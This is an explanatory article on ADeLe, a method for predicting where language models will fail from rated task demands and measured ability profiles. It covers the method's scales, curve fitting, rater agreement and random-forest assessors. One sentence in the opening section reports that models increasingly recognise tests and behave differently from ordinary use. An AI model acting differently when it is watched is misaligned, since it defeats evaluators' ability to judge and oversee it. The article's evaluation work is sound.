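# Predicting AI failures before release from measured ability profiles

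## Why a test score does not say where a system will fail

An ability profile records how demanding a task an AI system can handle on each of several scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. Researchers build one by testing the system on thousands of questions whose demands they have rated. Anyone can then rate a new task on the same scales and compare the ratings with the profile to estimate the system's chance of success before it attempts the task. The most developed version is ADeLe (AI Evaluation with Demand Levels), which a team led by the University of Cambridge published in the journal *Nature* in April 2026. *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), Cambridge Judge Business School's summary for general readers, compares the profile to a fingerprint. Researchers developed the method because they were dissatisfied with the usual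 way of testing AI systems, which is to count right answers.

### How developers test a system before release

A general-purpose AI system, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, has no fixed list of jobs. The same model may summarise contracts and debug software, and nobody can test every use in advance, so developers and outside evaluators test a sample. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of methods. In red-teaming, people or automated programs attack the system to find its weak points. Auditors review how a model performs, or whether its developer complies with standards and policies. In field tests, evaluators use the system in a real setting. One of the most common tools is the benchmark, a standardised test on a fixed set of tasks meant to represent real use.

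A benchmark is a set of instances, each of which is one question or task, such as an algebra problem or a bug to fix. A system's performance on a benchmark is the share of instances it gets right, so a model that answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly has a performance of 80%.

Bengio and colleagues note that companies and governments rely partly on test scores when deciding whether to release a model, although results from before deployment do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be afterwards. They call this the "evaluation gap" and give several causes. Some benchmarks saturate, meaning that many models score close to the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes them. Models increasingly recognise that they are being tested and behave differently than they would in ordinary use. Test conditions also differ from real ones, especially when people use a system for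 a new purpose. Red-teaming can adapt to the system in a way that a fixed benchmark cannot, but a red team that finds nothing has not shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little time or access.

AI capabilities are also "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues put it. Early in 2026, leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but still made mistakes when counting the objects in a picture. Human experts who can solve hard problems can usually solve easy ones too, but it isn't safe to assume this of AI systems. A user who knows only that a model is good overall therefore has little idea which tasks not to give it.

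### What an average leaves out

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) begin *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, the *Nature* paper on ADeLe, with an example of this problem. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that works through a problem in steps before answering, scored 79.8% on questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Based on that score alone, the predicted chance that the model will solve any particular question from the benchmark is 79.8%. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out in the preprint of the same title that this prediction stays the same even when one question is known to be very easy and another very difficult.

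A forecaster who predicted a 79.8% chance of success on every question in the benchmark would match the overall success rate but could not tell which questions the system would fail. Researchers use AUROC to measure how well a forecast separates later successes from later failures, with 0.5 being chance and 1 being perfect. Predicting the average for every question scores exactly 0.5. The average also matches the success rate on new questions only as long as they resemble the old ones.

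Two systems can get the same benchmark score but fail on different kinds of questions. Suppose both score 80% on a benchmark of 80 easy questions and 20 hard ones. The first solves every easy question and fails every hard one, while the second has a one-in-five chance of failing any question, whatever its difficulty. Users of the first system can avoid all its failures by not giving it hard questions, but users of the second have to check every answer.

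The average also depends on what the designers put into the benchmark. Zhou and colleagues compared the scores of one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B (a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1), on four benchmarks commonly cited as tests of reasoning. It got 90.5% on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of advanced science questions. On OlymMATH, which consists of competition mathematics, it got 61.8% on the easier half and 13.3% on the harder half. A reader could conclude that the model reasons well or hardly at all, depending on which score they looked at.

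By the ADeLe ratings, the two halves of OlymMATH differ only in how much reasoning they require, which explains why the model did so much worse on the harder half. GPQA requires less reasoning than the easier half, but the model did slightly worse on it because its questions also require a lot of knowledge of natural and applied science. A benchmark's name is also a poor guide to what it tests. MedCalcBench was designed to test medical calculation, but by the same ratings it largely tests whether a model can find the relevant details in the text it receives.

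### Performance and ability

Performance depends on both the system and the questions, so a score changes when the questions do, even if the system stays the same. A prospective user needs a measure of the system alone, and ADeLe proposes ability. A written rubric assigns each question a demand level on each scale, from 0 (no demand) to 5+ (very high demand). A system's ability on a scale is the demand level at which it succeeds half the time.

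Zhou and colleagues illustrate the contrast with Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, a large model from Meta. It correctly answered 62% of about 3,800 questions on which no other demand was higher than knowledge of natural science, and its estimated ability on the natural science scale was 4.3. This means that the model has an even chance of answering a question at level 4.3 correctly. Its chance is better at level 3, much better at level 2, and worse at level 5.

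Now suppose someone adds 500 copies of each of the 699 level 5 questions to the set. The copies make up more than 99% of the enlarged set, so the model's average score falls to roughly its success rate at level 5, which is below 40%. Its knowledge of physics and chemistry has not changed. Its ability is still 4.3, because the estimate comes from a curve of success rate against demand level, and the copies do not change the success rate at any level. Benchmark designers do something similar on a smaller scale when they add harder questions to a saturated test, and the resulting drop in scores is not evidence of a weaker model.

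The example is arithmetic, though, and its result follows from the definition of ability. A real trial would add new level-5 questions from another source. If those were hard for a reason the rubrics don't cover, the success rate at level 5 would fall, and so would the estimated ability. So the claim that ability belongs to the system alone holds only if the scales capture most of what makes a question difficult for a machine. The only way to find out whether they do is to test predictions on unfamiliar questions.

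### Predictable AI

Several of the researchers behind ADeLe had argued for years that anticipating failure deserves to be a goal in its own right. They named this goal "predictable AI" in a 2023 preprint, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, and a longer journal version by Zhou, Casares and colleagues appeared under the same title in January 2026. Their opening example is a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel. Engineers may well be able to explain the failure afterwards, but the researchers care more about whether anyone could have foreseen it, because without foresight, deploying such systems is a kind of lottery.

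The journal version describes six imaginary self-driving systems, A to F, that all average 62.5% but differ in where they fail. Car A's success depends almost entirely on how winding the road is, and car B's on how foggy the weather is. Predicting the success of C and D requires knowing both. E and F follow no simple pattern in either. A passenger with a map and a weather report can use car A quite safely by declining trips on winding roads, but can't tell which trips to decline in car F, even though the two cars have the same average score.

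Zhou and colleagues distinguish three standards that an engineer might aim for. A *provably* valid system is correct for every input, which is out of reach for general-purpose AI because no complete specification exists to check it against. A *probably* valid system does well on average, which is the goal of most machine learning. A *predictably* valid system may fail often, but people can tell in advance where. For a self-driving car, they would need to predict whether it will arrive safely, but not each turn of the steering wheel.

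They also give the idea a formal definition. Write *i* for an instance, *s* for a system and *u* for a user, and let *V* stand for whether the outcome is good, in the sense of a correct answer or a safe arrival. A predictor p̂ takes *i*, *s* and *u* and returns a probability for *V*. A scoring rule *S* then compares that probability with *v*, the actual outcome, and gives a penalty. The unpredictability of the whole arrangement is the smallest average penalty that any predictor in some permitted family *F* can achieve:

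Q = min E[ S( p̂(V | i, s, u), v ) ], with the minimum over all p̂ in *F*.

One suitable rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If predictors can see whether a question is easy or hard, the best predictor is never wrong about the earlier imaginary system that fails exactly on the hard questions, so Q is 0. For the imaginary system that fails at random, the best forecast is 0.8 every time, so Q is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. A forecaster who knows only the average success rate scores 0.16 for both systems.

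Under this definition, predictability depends on what the predictor can see. A system may look erratic only because nobody has yet described its tasks in the right terms. Car A would look erratic to a passenger who had a weather report but no map. Ability profiles are an attempt to find the right terms for language models, using reasoning and knowledge demands instead of bends and fog. Some uncertainty will remain under any description (another driver may swerve without warning), and a system that behaves randomly adds more.

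Zhou and colleagues argue that predictability should take priority over performance. They point out that a human driver cannot usefully stand by to take over in difficult conditions if nobody can tell when those conditions are coming. Legal liability also depends on whether somebody could have foreseen the harm. Their milder claim, that the more predictable of two otherwise equal systems is preferable, is easier to accept than this priority. One of their own examples shows that predictability is not enough. A program that sorts customer complaints into five departments and always picks a wrong one is perfectly predictable but useless. A car that arrives safely on 99.9% of trips but fails in ways nobody can foresee may still be a better buy than car A, depending on how bad the failures are and whether the owner can stay at home when the road is winding.

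### The claim that profiles can anticipate failure

In 2026 Microsoft Research, some of whose researchers worked on ADeLe, presented the method to a wider public. Microsoft's *ADeLe* makes the claim examined here, that comparing a model's profile with a task's demands makes it possible to "explain and anticipate potential failures before deployment". As evidence, Microsoft cites the method's accuracy of about 88% in predicting the results of models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B.

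The experiments did not test prediction "before deployment". Zhou and colleagues studied 15 language models that were already public and predicted whether each would correctly answer benchmark questions that the predictor had not seen. This is a fair test of prediction, but it does not show whether a developer could forecast an unreleased system's failures and have the forecast match what users encounter. In a short 2026 piece urging others to adopt the method, the ADeLe Team acknowledge that its first version dates from March 2025 and that much more powerful models and agents (systems that carry out long series of actions on their own) have come out since.

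The value of predicting failures from ability profiles depends partly on calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and what happens. If a predictor gives each of a thousand requests an 80% chance of success, about 800 of them should succeed. If only 600 do, a developer who relies on the prediction may be worse off than one with no forecast. The value also depends on transfer. The ADeLe Team object to average scores because these assume that test conditions match the conditions of use, so their own predictions have to hold up on tasks unlike those in the tests, and ideally for systems that nobody has evaluated yet.

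Deciding whether to release a system requires more than the probability that an answer will be wrong. Someone also has to judge how much harm wrong answers would cause, and choose how much risk is acceptable and for which uses. Bengio and colleagues report that no established mechanism exists for validating developers' choices about risk before a model is released.

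## What an ability profile is and how it is measured

An ADeLe ability profile consists of 18 abilities, one for each scale. To measure them, Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate thousands of benchmark questions against the rubrics, ran 15 AI systems on those questions and, for each system and scale, fitted a curve of success against demand. Because the ratings don't depend on which system is tested, profiling a new system only requires running it on the questions and fitting the curves.

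### The 18 scales

Zhou and colleagues started from a taxonomy of 14 capabilities that draws on human psychology, animal cognition and AI. Tolan and colleagues had used it in 2021 to record, as yes or no, whether various jobs and benchmarks require each capability. Zhou and colleagues adapted the seven that apply to text, dropping auditory processing, for example, and split some of them to make 11 scales. They added five scales for knowledge, because a system can reason well and still know no chemistry, and two for features that make a question harder without requiring more skill. The table condenses the definitions on the project's website, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

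| Group | Scale | What it rates |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Attention and scan | Finding particular elements in a stream of information |
| | Verbal comprehension | Understanding texts and ideas |
| | Verbal expression | Putting ideas into words |
| | Conceptualisation, learning and abstraction | Forming new concepts, drawing analogies, generalising from examples |
| | Identifying relevant information | Telling what helps to solve the task from what does not |
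| | Critical thinking processes | Monitoring and steering several lines of thought |
| | Calibrating knowns and unknowns | Recognising the limits of one's own knowledge |
| | Mind modelling and social cognition | Working out what others believe, want, intend and feel |
| | Logical reasoning | Applying rules or procedures to premises |
| | Quantitative reasoning | Working with numbers and quantities |
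| | Spatio-physical reasoning | Understanding spatial relations and physical interactions |
| Knowledge | Applied sciences | Medicine, law, education, engineering |
| | Everyday knowledge | What most people in a society pick up from daily life and the media |
| | Formal sciences | Mathematics, logic, computer science, statistics |
| | Natural sciences | Physics, chemistry, biology |
| | Social sciences and humanities | History, psychology, literature, philosophy |
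| Extraneous | Atypicality | How unlikely it is that the question has appeared on the internet or in textbooks or tests |
| | Volume | How long a competent person needs to read and complete the task |

Each rubric describes six levels, from 0 to 5+, and gives three example questions per level. On the knowledge scales, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary school, middle school, high school, undergraduate and graduate study.

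Zhou and colleagues wanted a 4 in chemistry to mean something comparable to a 4 in logic, so they tied all the scales to the rule of thumb that roughly one person in 10^(*l* − 1) can answer a question at level *l*. That is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. In the formal version, a random sample of 10^*l* people should have at least a 95% chance of including someone who answers correctly. They based the rule on educational attainment statistics and used it to guide the wording of the rubrics. A rater assigns each question's level by reading the question, not by testing it on thousands of people.

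They also treat the levels as a ratio scale, on which a question at level 6 is twice as demanding as one at level 3. They take this to mean that the log odds of success (the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) should halve when the demand doubles. The curves they fit don't have this property, because on a logistic curve the log odds fall by the same amount with every extra level. This doesn't affect the 50% point, but it is a reason not to read an ability of 4 as "twice as able" as an ability of 2.

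### Three ways a question can mislead

A system's answers can misrepresent its abilities because of how a question was set. For example, the system may have seen the question during training and memorised the answer, which makes it look more able than it is. The atypicality scale is meant to capture this by rating common exam questions low and newly invented ones high.

The Volume scale covers long tasks made of easy parts. Suppose an exercise consists of ten simple additions and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A system that gets each addition right 98% of the time will get the whole exercise right only about 82% of the time. Without a separate scale for length, the extra failures would be mistaken for poor arithmetic. Volume levels follow the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to do the task.

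Unguessability is the chance that someone who guesses or follows obvious cues will get the answer wrong. It is 75% for a question with four options and close to 100% for a good open-ended one. A program computes it from the number of options, so it needs no rubric. The ability profile leaves it out because it is a percentage rather than a demand that a system could meet, but Zhou and colleagues use it when they predict success.

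### Choosing and rating the questions

The researchers took their questions from existing benchmarks. They searched the 2024 proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing for papers with "bench" in the title, and added some benchmarks from other sources. They kept a benchmark only if models at GPT-4's level scored below 75% on it, a program could check the answers, and any multiple-choice questions had at least four options. This left 20 benchmarks from nine papers, divided into 63 tasks.

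The team took up to 500 questions from each task, for an initial collection of 21,996. They then used OpenAI's GPT-4o to look for questions that were subjective or ambiguous or had wrong reference answers, and removed the 16% of the collection with the worst scores. This probably removed some good questions too. A human reviewer checked 50 of the reference answers that GPT-4o had marked as wrong, and agreed in 32% of cases, disagreed in 6% and could not tell in 62%.

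The last big cut, of about 12%, came from the grading. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet both judged whether GPT-4o's answers were correct, and the team dropped the questions on which the two graders did not clearly agree. The final collection has 16,108 questions. More than a third come from a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subjects from law to physics, while one language benchmark contributed 29.

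GPT-4o also rated the demands of each question on each scale. For each rating, it received the scale's rubric and the question, reasoned step by step, and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. It produced 289,944 ratings in total. For example, a question involving a medical calculation about a 58-year-old man got a 5 for knowledge of applied sciences, a 4 for natural sciences, a 3 for logical reasoning and a 0 for social cognition.

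### From answers to a curve

Questions like this one make it hard to measure one ability at a time. A system could get the calculation wrong because it lacks medical knowledge, is weak in chemistry or makes a slip in reasoning. Questions that require only natural science would avoid this problem, but hardly any exist. Covering every combination of levels is also impossible, since 19 dimensions with six levels each would need 6^19 questions, or about 600 trillion.

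Zhou and colleagues use a compromise they call the "dominant slice", in which a question counts towards a scale only if none of its other demands is higher. The medical calculation therefore counts as a level 5 question for applied sciences. It doesn't count for natural sciences, where its level is 4, because a failure could easily be due to the higher medical demand.

Ties are allowed, so a question with a 4 in both chemistry and mathematics counts for both. The numbers of questions printed with the published curves add up to about 50,600 across the 18 scales, so the average question counts for about three scales. The 18 abilities are therefore not measured independently. The rule also lets other demands rise along with the one being measured. At level 2 of natural science, no question requires more than level 2 of anything else, but at level 5 a question may also require level 5 mathematics.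 Some of the drop in success along the natural science curve may be due to mathematics.

The natural science curve for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct shows how the rest of the procedure works. The rule leaves 3,785 of the 16,108 questions: none at level 1, 57 at level 2, 663 at level 3, 2,366 at level 4 and 699 at level 5. The researchers compute the share that the model got right at each level and fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from near 1 to near 0:

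P(success at level *d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*d* − *a*)))

Here *a* is the level at which the chance of success is one half, and *k* is the steepness of the curve. The fit gives equal weight to all levels with at least 100 questions, so the many questions at level 4 do not outweigh those at level 3. Levels with fewer questions get less weight, in proportion to their size. The researchers also add an artificial point, or anchor, with zero success at level 20, and give it as much weight as all the real points together. This ensures that the curve goes down.

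With Llama's *a* of 4.3 and an illustrative steepness of 1, the chance of success would be 91% at level 2, 79% at level 3, 57% at level 4 and 33% at level 5. Knowing the demand level is nearly enough to predict whether a system will succeed when the curve is steep, but helps little when it is flat. Across the 15 systems, the curves for attention and for calibrating knowns and unknowns are steep, and those for knowledge of social sciences are much flatter.

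Zhou and colleagues usually describe ability as the 50% point, but their formal definition is the area under the curve from level 0 upwards. For a logistic curve, this area works out as

area = *a* + (1/*k*) ln(1 + e^(−*ka*)).

With a steepness of 1, the second term for Llama is only about 0.01, so the two definitions give nearly the same answer. They differ more for weak systems. If a system's 50% point is at level 0.5, the area is about 0.97, a level at which the system succeeds only 38% of the time. The researchers prefer the area because it can never be negative, even for a system that fails most of the easiest questions, and it would still work with a different type of curve.

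The anchor matters most for strong systems. Llama's curve passes through 50% between levels 4 and 5, where there are plenty of questions, so the anchor has little influence. If a system still answers most level 5 questions correctly, its 50% point lies beyond the data and depends heavily on the assumption that success reaches zero at level 20. Several published abilities are above 5. They would probably have been lower with an anchor at level 10, so they are better read as "above the range of the test" than as measurements.

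### What the first profiles looked like

The 15 systems were six from OpenAI, five from Meta's Llama family and four that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger R1. Zhou and colleagues found that a model's ability on the knowledge scales depended mostly on its size. Models trained to reason in steps before answering, such as OpenAI's o1, did better at logical and quantitative reasoning, at identifying relevant information and, to the researchers' surprise, at social cognition. In both the Llama and DeepSeek families, the largest model was only slightly more able than the second largest.

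ADeLe-Light, a shorter version of the test with 6,179 questions, produced nearly the same profiles at about a third of the cost. To make it, the researchers identified questions whose demand profiles closely resembled those of their neighbours and randomly removed 90% of them. They recommend the short version for comparing models during development and the full one for final results.

### How far the ratings can be trusted

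Errors in the ratings would make the profiles wrong, so Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with human ratings. They drew 50 questions for each of the 18 scales, 900 in all, and divided them among five raters so that three people rated each question. If the highest and lowest ratings were at least two levels apart, the raters discussed the question until they agreed. Otherwise, the researchers used the majority rating.

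They measured agreement with an index called r_WG, which compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random ratings would have. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and researchers generally regard anything above 0.7 as good. Before any discussion, the human raters' agreement averaged 0.83, ranging from 0.70 for knowledge of social sciences to 0.91. The agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o averaged 0.86, ranging from 0.75 for applied sciences to 0.94. (The preprint in one place calls this second figure a Spearman correlation, but its own table and the *Nature* supplement give it as r_WG.)

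By the standard formula, two ratings one level apart on a six-level scale score 0.83, so an average index of 0.86 is compatible with a typical disagreement of nearly one level. It does not mean that 86% of the ratings were identical. In the illustration above, one level is the difference between a 79% and a 57% chance of success. Random errors of this size partly cancel out when thousands of questions go into a curve, but they are more serious when predicting whether a system will manage one particular task.

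All five raters co-wrote the paper, so the results show that people closely involved in the project can apply the rubrics consistently, and that GPT-4o's ratings come close to theirs. The results don't show whether a hospital or a regulator would arrive at the same levels. Even these raters sometimes disagreed, which they attributed to unfamiliar English words, questions beyond their expertise, cultural differences and, in a few cases, probably tiredness. Zhou and colleagues don't regard human ratings as the truth, and think a rubric must also predict success.

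Zhou and colleagues ran several further checks for the *Nature* version. When they shuffled the answer options of 200 multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o rate the questions again, its agreement with its earlier ratings was 0.92. They also had other models do the rating. Agreement with the human consensus was 0.83 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model. The method evidently doesn't depend on one company's model, but it needs a capable one.

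GPT-4o's several roles are more of a concern, because it screened the questions, rated their demands, helped grade the answers and was also one of the 15 systems tested. If it underestimated the difficulty of specifically the questions it could not solve, its own profile would be misleading. To test for this, the researchers calculated the correlation, for each scale, between GPT-4o's departures from the human ratings and its failures on the questions. The average was −0.06, so they concluded that the two are barely related.

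The average is weak evidence, though, because positive and negative correlations cancel out. The individual correlations range from −0.35 to 0.38. With 50 questions per scale, chance would produce a correlation beyond about ±0.28 roughly one time in 20, and five of the 18 scales exceed that. The correlations are modest, but on some scales GPT-4o's rating errors seem to be related to its failures.

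GPT-4o's large errors also tend to be overestimates. The researchers looked for questions on which GPT-4o and the human consensus differed by at least two levels on the question's dominant scale. They found cases in which GPT-4o's rating was higher, but none in which it was lower. For example, people rated a question about the results of fertilisation 0 for applied sciences, while GPT-4o rated it 4. If GPT-4o rates easy questions too high, systems appear to succeed at harder questions than they do, which inflates their measured abilities.

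### A scale with few questions

Natural science is relatively easy to measure because the benchmarks of 2024 contained many science questions. Social cognition is much harder. Under the dominant-slice rule, only 343 questions count towards it for most of the systems: 53 at level 2, 138 at level 3, 139 at level 4 and 13 at level 5. With only 13 questions, a system with a true success rate of 50% could easily get anywhere from three to ten right. In the *Nature* supplement, the average confidence interval for the success rate at level 5 is about seven times as wide for social cognition as for natural science.

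This affects one of the more interesting findings, that models trained to reason in steps are better at social cognition. The preprint advises caution because the scale has only around 300 questions. The DeepSeek models are among those that seemed to benefit, but their social cognition curves are based on 1,237 questions, compared with 343 for the other 11 systems, although the captions describe the set-up as otherwise the same. A difference between the DeepSeek models and the other systems could therefore be due to the questions.

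More questions would solve only part of the problem, because the existing ones may not measure the right thing. One describes a celebrity who is the subject of gossip. If she stays silent, people will believe the rumours, and if she denies them, they will spread further. The test-taker must choose which of four conclusions must be true. Both the human raters and GPT-4o rated this question 5 for social cognition, and GPT-4o answered it correctly. But the question states everything relevant about how people will react, so it is mostly a logic puzzle with a social theme. Zhou and colleagues call such cases strange and suggest that either both ratings are wrong or something the scales do not cover affected the result.

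The human yardstick is also difficult to apply to social cognition. The preprint gives a classic test from developmental psychology as an example of a task that may be at level 4. Sally puts a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the child has to say where Sally will look for it. By the rule of thumb, only about one person in 1,000 should be able to answer a level 4 question, but most children pass this test by about the age of five. The rule makes sense for knowledge that people acquire through years of education, but it makes less sense for skills that nearly everyone has and that machines may lack.

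A social cognition score from this version of the test should therefore carry much less weight than a natural science score, even though the two look equally reliable on a chart. Verbal expression has the same problem, with only 290 questions. A developer trying to predict failures in a counselling chatbot, for example, would be relying on both of these scales, which are among the weakest.

### Profiles that depend on other systems

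ADeLe borrows much of its mathematics from item response theory (IRT), a standard approach in educational testing. IRT also puts test-takers and questions on a common scale. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability that someone with ability *θ* correctly answers a question of difficulty *b* is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *b*))).

More elaborate IRT models add a steepness for each question and a minimum success rate to account for guessing. The IRT curve has the same shape as Llama's, but IRT and ADeLe determine difficulty differently. In IRT, a program estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of people's answers, so a question counts as difficult if the people in the table tended to get it wrong. In ADeLe, a rater assigns the level from the text of the question, before any system has tried to answer it.

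Zhou and colleagues see two drawbacks in the IRT approach. First, standard IRT cannot estimate a question's difficulty until somebody has attempted it, so it cannot predict who will get a new question right. Second, the estimates may change when the group of test-takers changes. In theory, if an IRT model fits well, a different group should change only the zero point and the unit of the scale. Human populations are stable enough for this to work reasonably well, but a new generation of AI systems arrives every year and may fail on different questions from the last.

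Zhou and colleagues cite studies using factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding a few hidden dimensions behind many test scores, as an example of this instability. Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed the benchmark scores of a population of language models and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Within months, Ilić and a colleague analysed another set of models and found only one general factor. Zhou and colleagues think the results most likely differed because the samples of models did, although they did not test this. Researchers using factor analysis must also decide what each factor means after finding it, whereas the ADeLe scales are defined from the start.

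The linear logistic test model, an older relative of IRT, is closer to ADeLe. It calculates a question's difficulty as a weighted sum of the demands experts list for it, so it can handle new questions. But it gives each test-taker only one overall ability score, and it still estimates the weights from a population of test-takers.

An ADeLe profile, by contrast, is based on the answers of a single system. This is possible because a machine can answer 16,108 questions, far more than any human test-taker would. Adding a new model doesn't change the other models' profiles, and a profile from 2025 can be compared with one from 2027 as long as the questions and ratings are the same.

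The drawback of this independence is that rubric-based ratings can miss sources of difficulty that IRT captures. IRT estimates a question's difficulty from actual failures, whatever their cause. If language models fail a question because of an odd turn of phrase, IRT will record it as difficult, whereas a rater working from the rubrics may see nothing unusual and give it a low level. Population methods can also require much less testing. Researchers have used IRT to select a small, informative part of a benchmark and estimate a new model's score on the whole benchmark from that part alone.

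An ability profile also depends on the questions used to measure it. The researchers chose benchmarks that were hard for GPT-4-level models, and the results of the dominant-slice rule depend on which demands occur together in the collection. In the current collection, two pairs of scales have correlations above 0.8, both involving conceptualisation, learning and abstraction. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge in the *Nature* supplement that this dependence may lead to poor calibration when questions mix many demands. For example, a system's measured natural science ability would be different if every question that required hard science also required hard mathematics.

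### Human categories for machines

A more basic objection is that the scales come largely from human psychology. Psychologists group human abilities as they do because people who are good at one kind of task tend to be good at certain others. Language models develop differently, and their failures may not fall into the same groups. A profile could then describe a model in terms of human abilities without identifying what makes it fail.

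Zhou and colleagues answer that they left out human categories that seemed uninformative about AI systems, such as working memory and processing speed, and that the taxonomy they started from was meant to cover animals and machines as well as people. One could in principle derive categories from the behaviour of machines alone, but they argue that the population of machines is too arbitrary and changes too quickly. They also want people to understand the results, and they concede in the *Nature* supplement that, for this reason, every taxonomy reflects a culture.

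Their main defence is that models generally fail more often as demand levels rise, which would not happen if human categories were irrelevant to machines. The researchers tested each scale separately, using only questions on which that scale was dominant. Higher levels went with lower success on 17 of the 18 scales, and the correlation was stronger than 0.25 on 14 of them. It was weak for social cognition, everyday knowledge and knowledge of social sciences, and spatio-physical reasoning showed no negative correlation.

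Zhou and colleagues say the results are weak because the benchmarks contain little that tests these four scales. That is plausible for social cognition and for spatio-physical reasoning, which has 618 questions. It is less convincing for everyday knowledge and knowledge of social sciences, which have more than 4,800 and about 2,950 questions respectively, by the counts printed with the curves.

Quantitative reasoning shows the clearer relationship even though it has fewer than 2,000 questions. A more likely explanation is that facts few people know are not necessarily hard for a model trained on much of the internet, so levels based on human education are less useful for predicting where it will fail.

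The researchers do not consider the list of scales final. Version 1.0, which the project's website still offered in May 2026, covers only text. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence invites others to add scales, levels and benchmarks. For more capable systems, Zhou and colleagues propose a second set of rubrics that would split the questions now rated 5+ into levels from 5 to 10+. The lower levels would stay the same so that old and new profiles remain comparable.

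## How a profile predicts failure on a specific task

An ability profile and a task's demand profile are lists of numbers on the same scales, so the obvious way to predict success is to compare them scale by scale. In the 2025 preprint, Zhou and colleagues imagine a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system exceeds the demands on three scales but falls two levels short on the second, and they predict that it will fail because of this shortfall.

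To get a probability, researchers need a rule for how much a shortfall on one scale matters when the system is strong on the others. They can choose the rule themselves or derive it by fitting a statistical model to the system's past results.

### A formula for combining the scales

In the *Nature* supplement, Zhou and colleagues try a rule that needs no training. For each scale, they subtract the demand *d* from the ability *a* and put the difference through the logistic function:

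σ(*a* − *d*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*)))

This is the same S-shaped curve that they fit to measure abilities, but with the steepness fixed at 1 on every scale. The simplification means that the formula needs only the 18 abilities, at the price of ignoring which scales have steep curves and which have flat ones. For the imaginary system, the values are:

| Scale | Ability | Demand | Difference | Logistic value |
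|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Third | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Fourth | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

The formula then combines the *n* values, written *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, in a generalised mean:

S = ((*x*₁^*r* + … + *x*ₙ^*r*) / *n*)^(1/*r*)

The number *r* controls how much the low values count. With *r* = 1, the result is the arithmetic mean, 0.67 here. As *r* approaches 0, it approaches the geometric mean (multiply the four values and take the fourth root), 0.52. As *r* becomes very negative, it approaches the minimum, 0.12. So for the same system and question, the choice of *r* can change the predicted chance of success from about two in three to about one in eight.

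The right choice depends on whether strength on one scale can make up for weakness on another, in which case psychometricians call the abilities compensatory. For example, someone who can't see a friend's face clearly may still recognise the voice, but good arithmetic can't usually make up for knowing no chemistry. Zhou and colleagues treat the imaginary system's abilities as non-compensatory when they predict that it will fail, and of the three means only the minimum clearly matches their prediction.

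Zhou and colleagues tested the formula on their 15 systems with *r* set to 0, 0.25 and 1, and the average AUROCs were 0.738, 0.757 and 0.741. They suggest that success on a question behaves like the geometric mean of the chances on the separate scales, because the scales with the largest shortfalls are the most informative. Their results hardly support this over the arithmetic mean, since the geometric mean separated successes from failures better for only six of the 15 systems. They also don't describe setting any questions aside for this test, so the measured abilities may partly reflect the same answers that the formula predicts.

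With 18 scales, averaging has a drawback that isn't apparent in the four-scale example. Suppose a system is two levels short on one scale and has three levels to spare on the other 17. The arithmetic mean is 0.91 and the geometric mean is 0.85, although by the reasoning of the toy case this system should fail. Both means are high because they count surplus ability even on scales the task doesn't require, such as social cognition for a chemistry question.

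Multiplying the 18 values underestimates the chance of success, although it would be the natural rule if success required enough of every ability. A system with three levels to spare on every scale would get only a 42% chance. Multiplication also assumes that failures on different scales are independent, which they can't be here because a single wrong answer can lower several curves at once.

The full formula has a nineteenth value, the chance of guessing correctly, which the example above leaves out. For a question with four options, this value is 0.25, and the formula averages it with the others. This lowers the prediction for a system that doesn't need to guess. Item response theory more sensibly treats the chance of guessing correctly as a minimum success rate. For an open-ended question that can't be guessed, a strict geometric mean would give every system a zero probability of success.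 Zhou and colleagues present the formula as one simple option among many, and a better one could fix some of these problems.

### Learning from a system's past results

The main predictions in the ADeLe work come from an assessor, a separate model that estimates a system's chance of success on a question without running the system on it. Zhou and colleagues train one assessor per system, using a table in which each row gives a question's 18 demand levels, its unguessability and whether the system answered it correctly.

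The assessor is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree sorts the questions into small groups of similar questions through a series of tests on the 19 values. One test might be whether the demand for formal science is above 3, and the next whether the question offers answer options. The tree's estimate for a question is the system's success rate in that question's group. The trees differ because each is trained on a different random sample of the questions, and the forest averages their estimates.

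The researchers test the forest on unseen questions by splitting the collection into ten parts, training on nine and predicting the tenth, and repeating this until they have predicted every part. This takes about four seconds per system on a laptop processor. For a new task, GPT-4o rates the demands and the forest returns a probability. The forest's average AUROC on unseen questions of familiar kinds is about 0.84, compared with 0.76 for the best version of the formula.

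The forest learns from the same answers used to fit the ability profile, but it doesn't use the profile itself. Its success therefore shows that demand levels contain information about which questions a system will fail. It is only indirect evidence that 18 abilities summarise a system well, or that subtracting demands from abilities is a good way to use them. The formula, which tests those ideas more directly, predicts failure less well.

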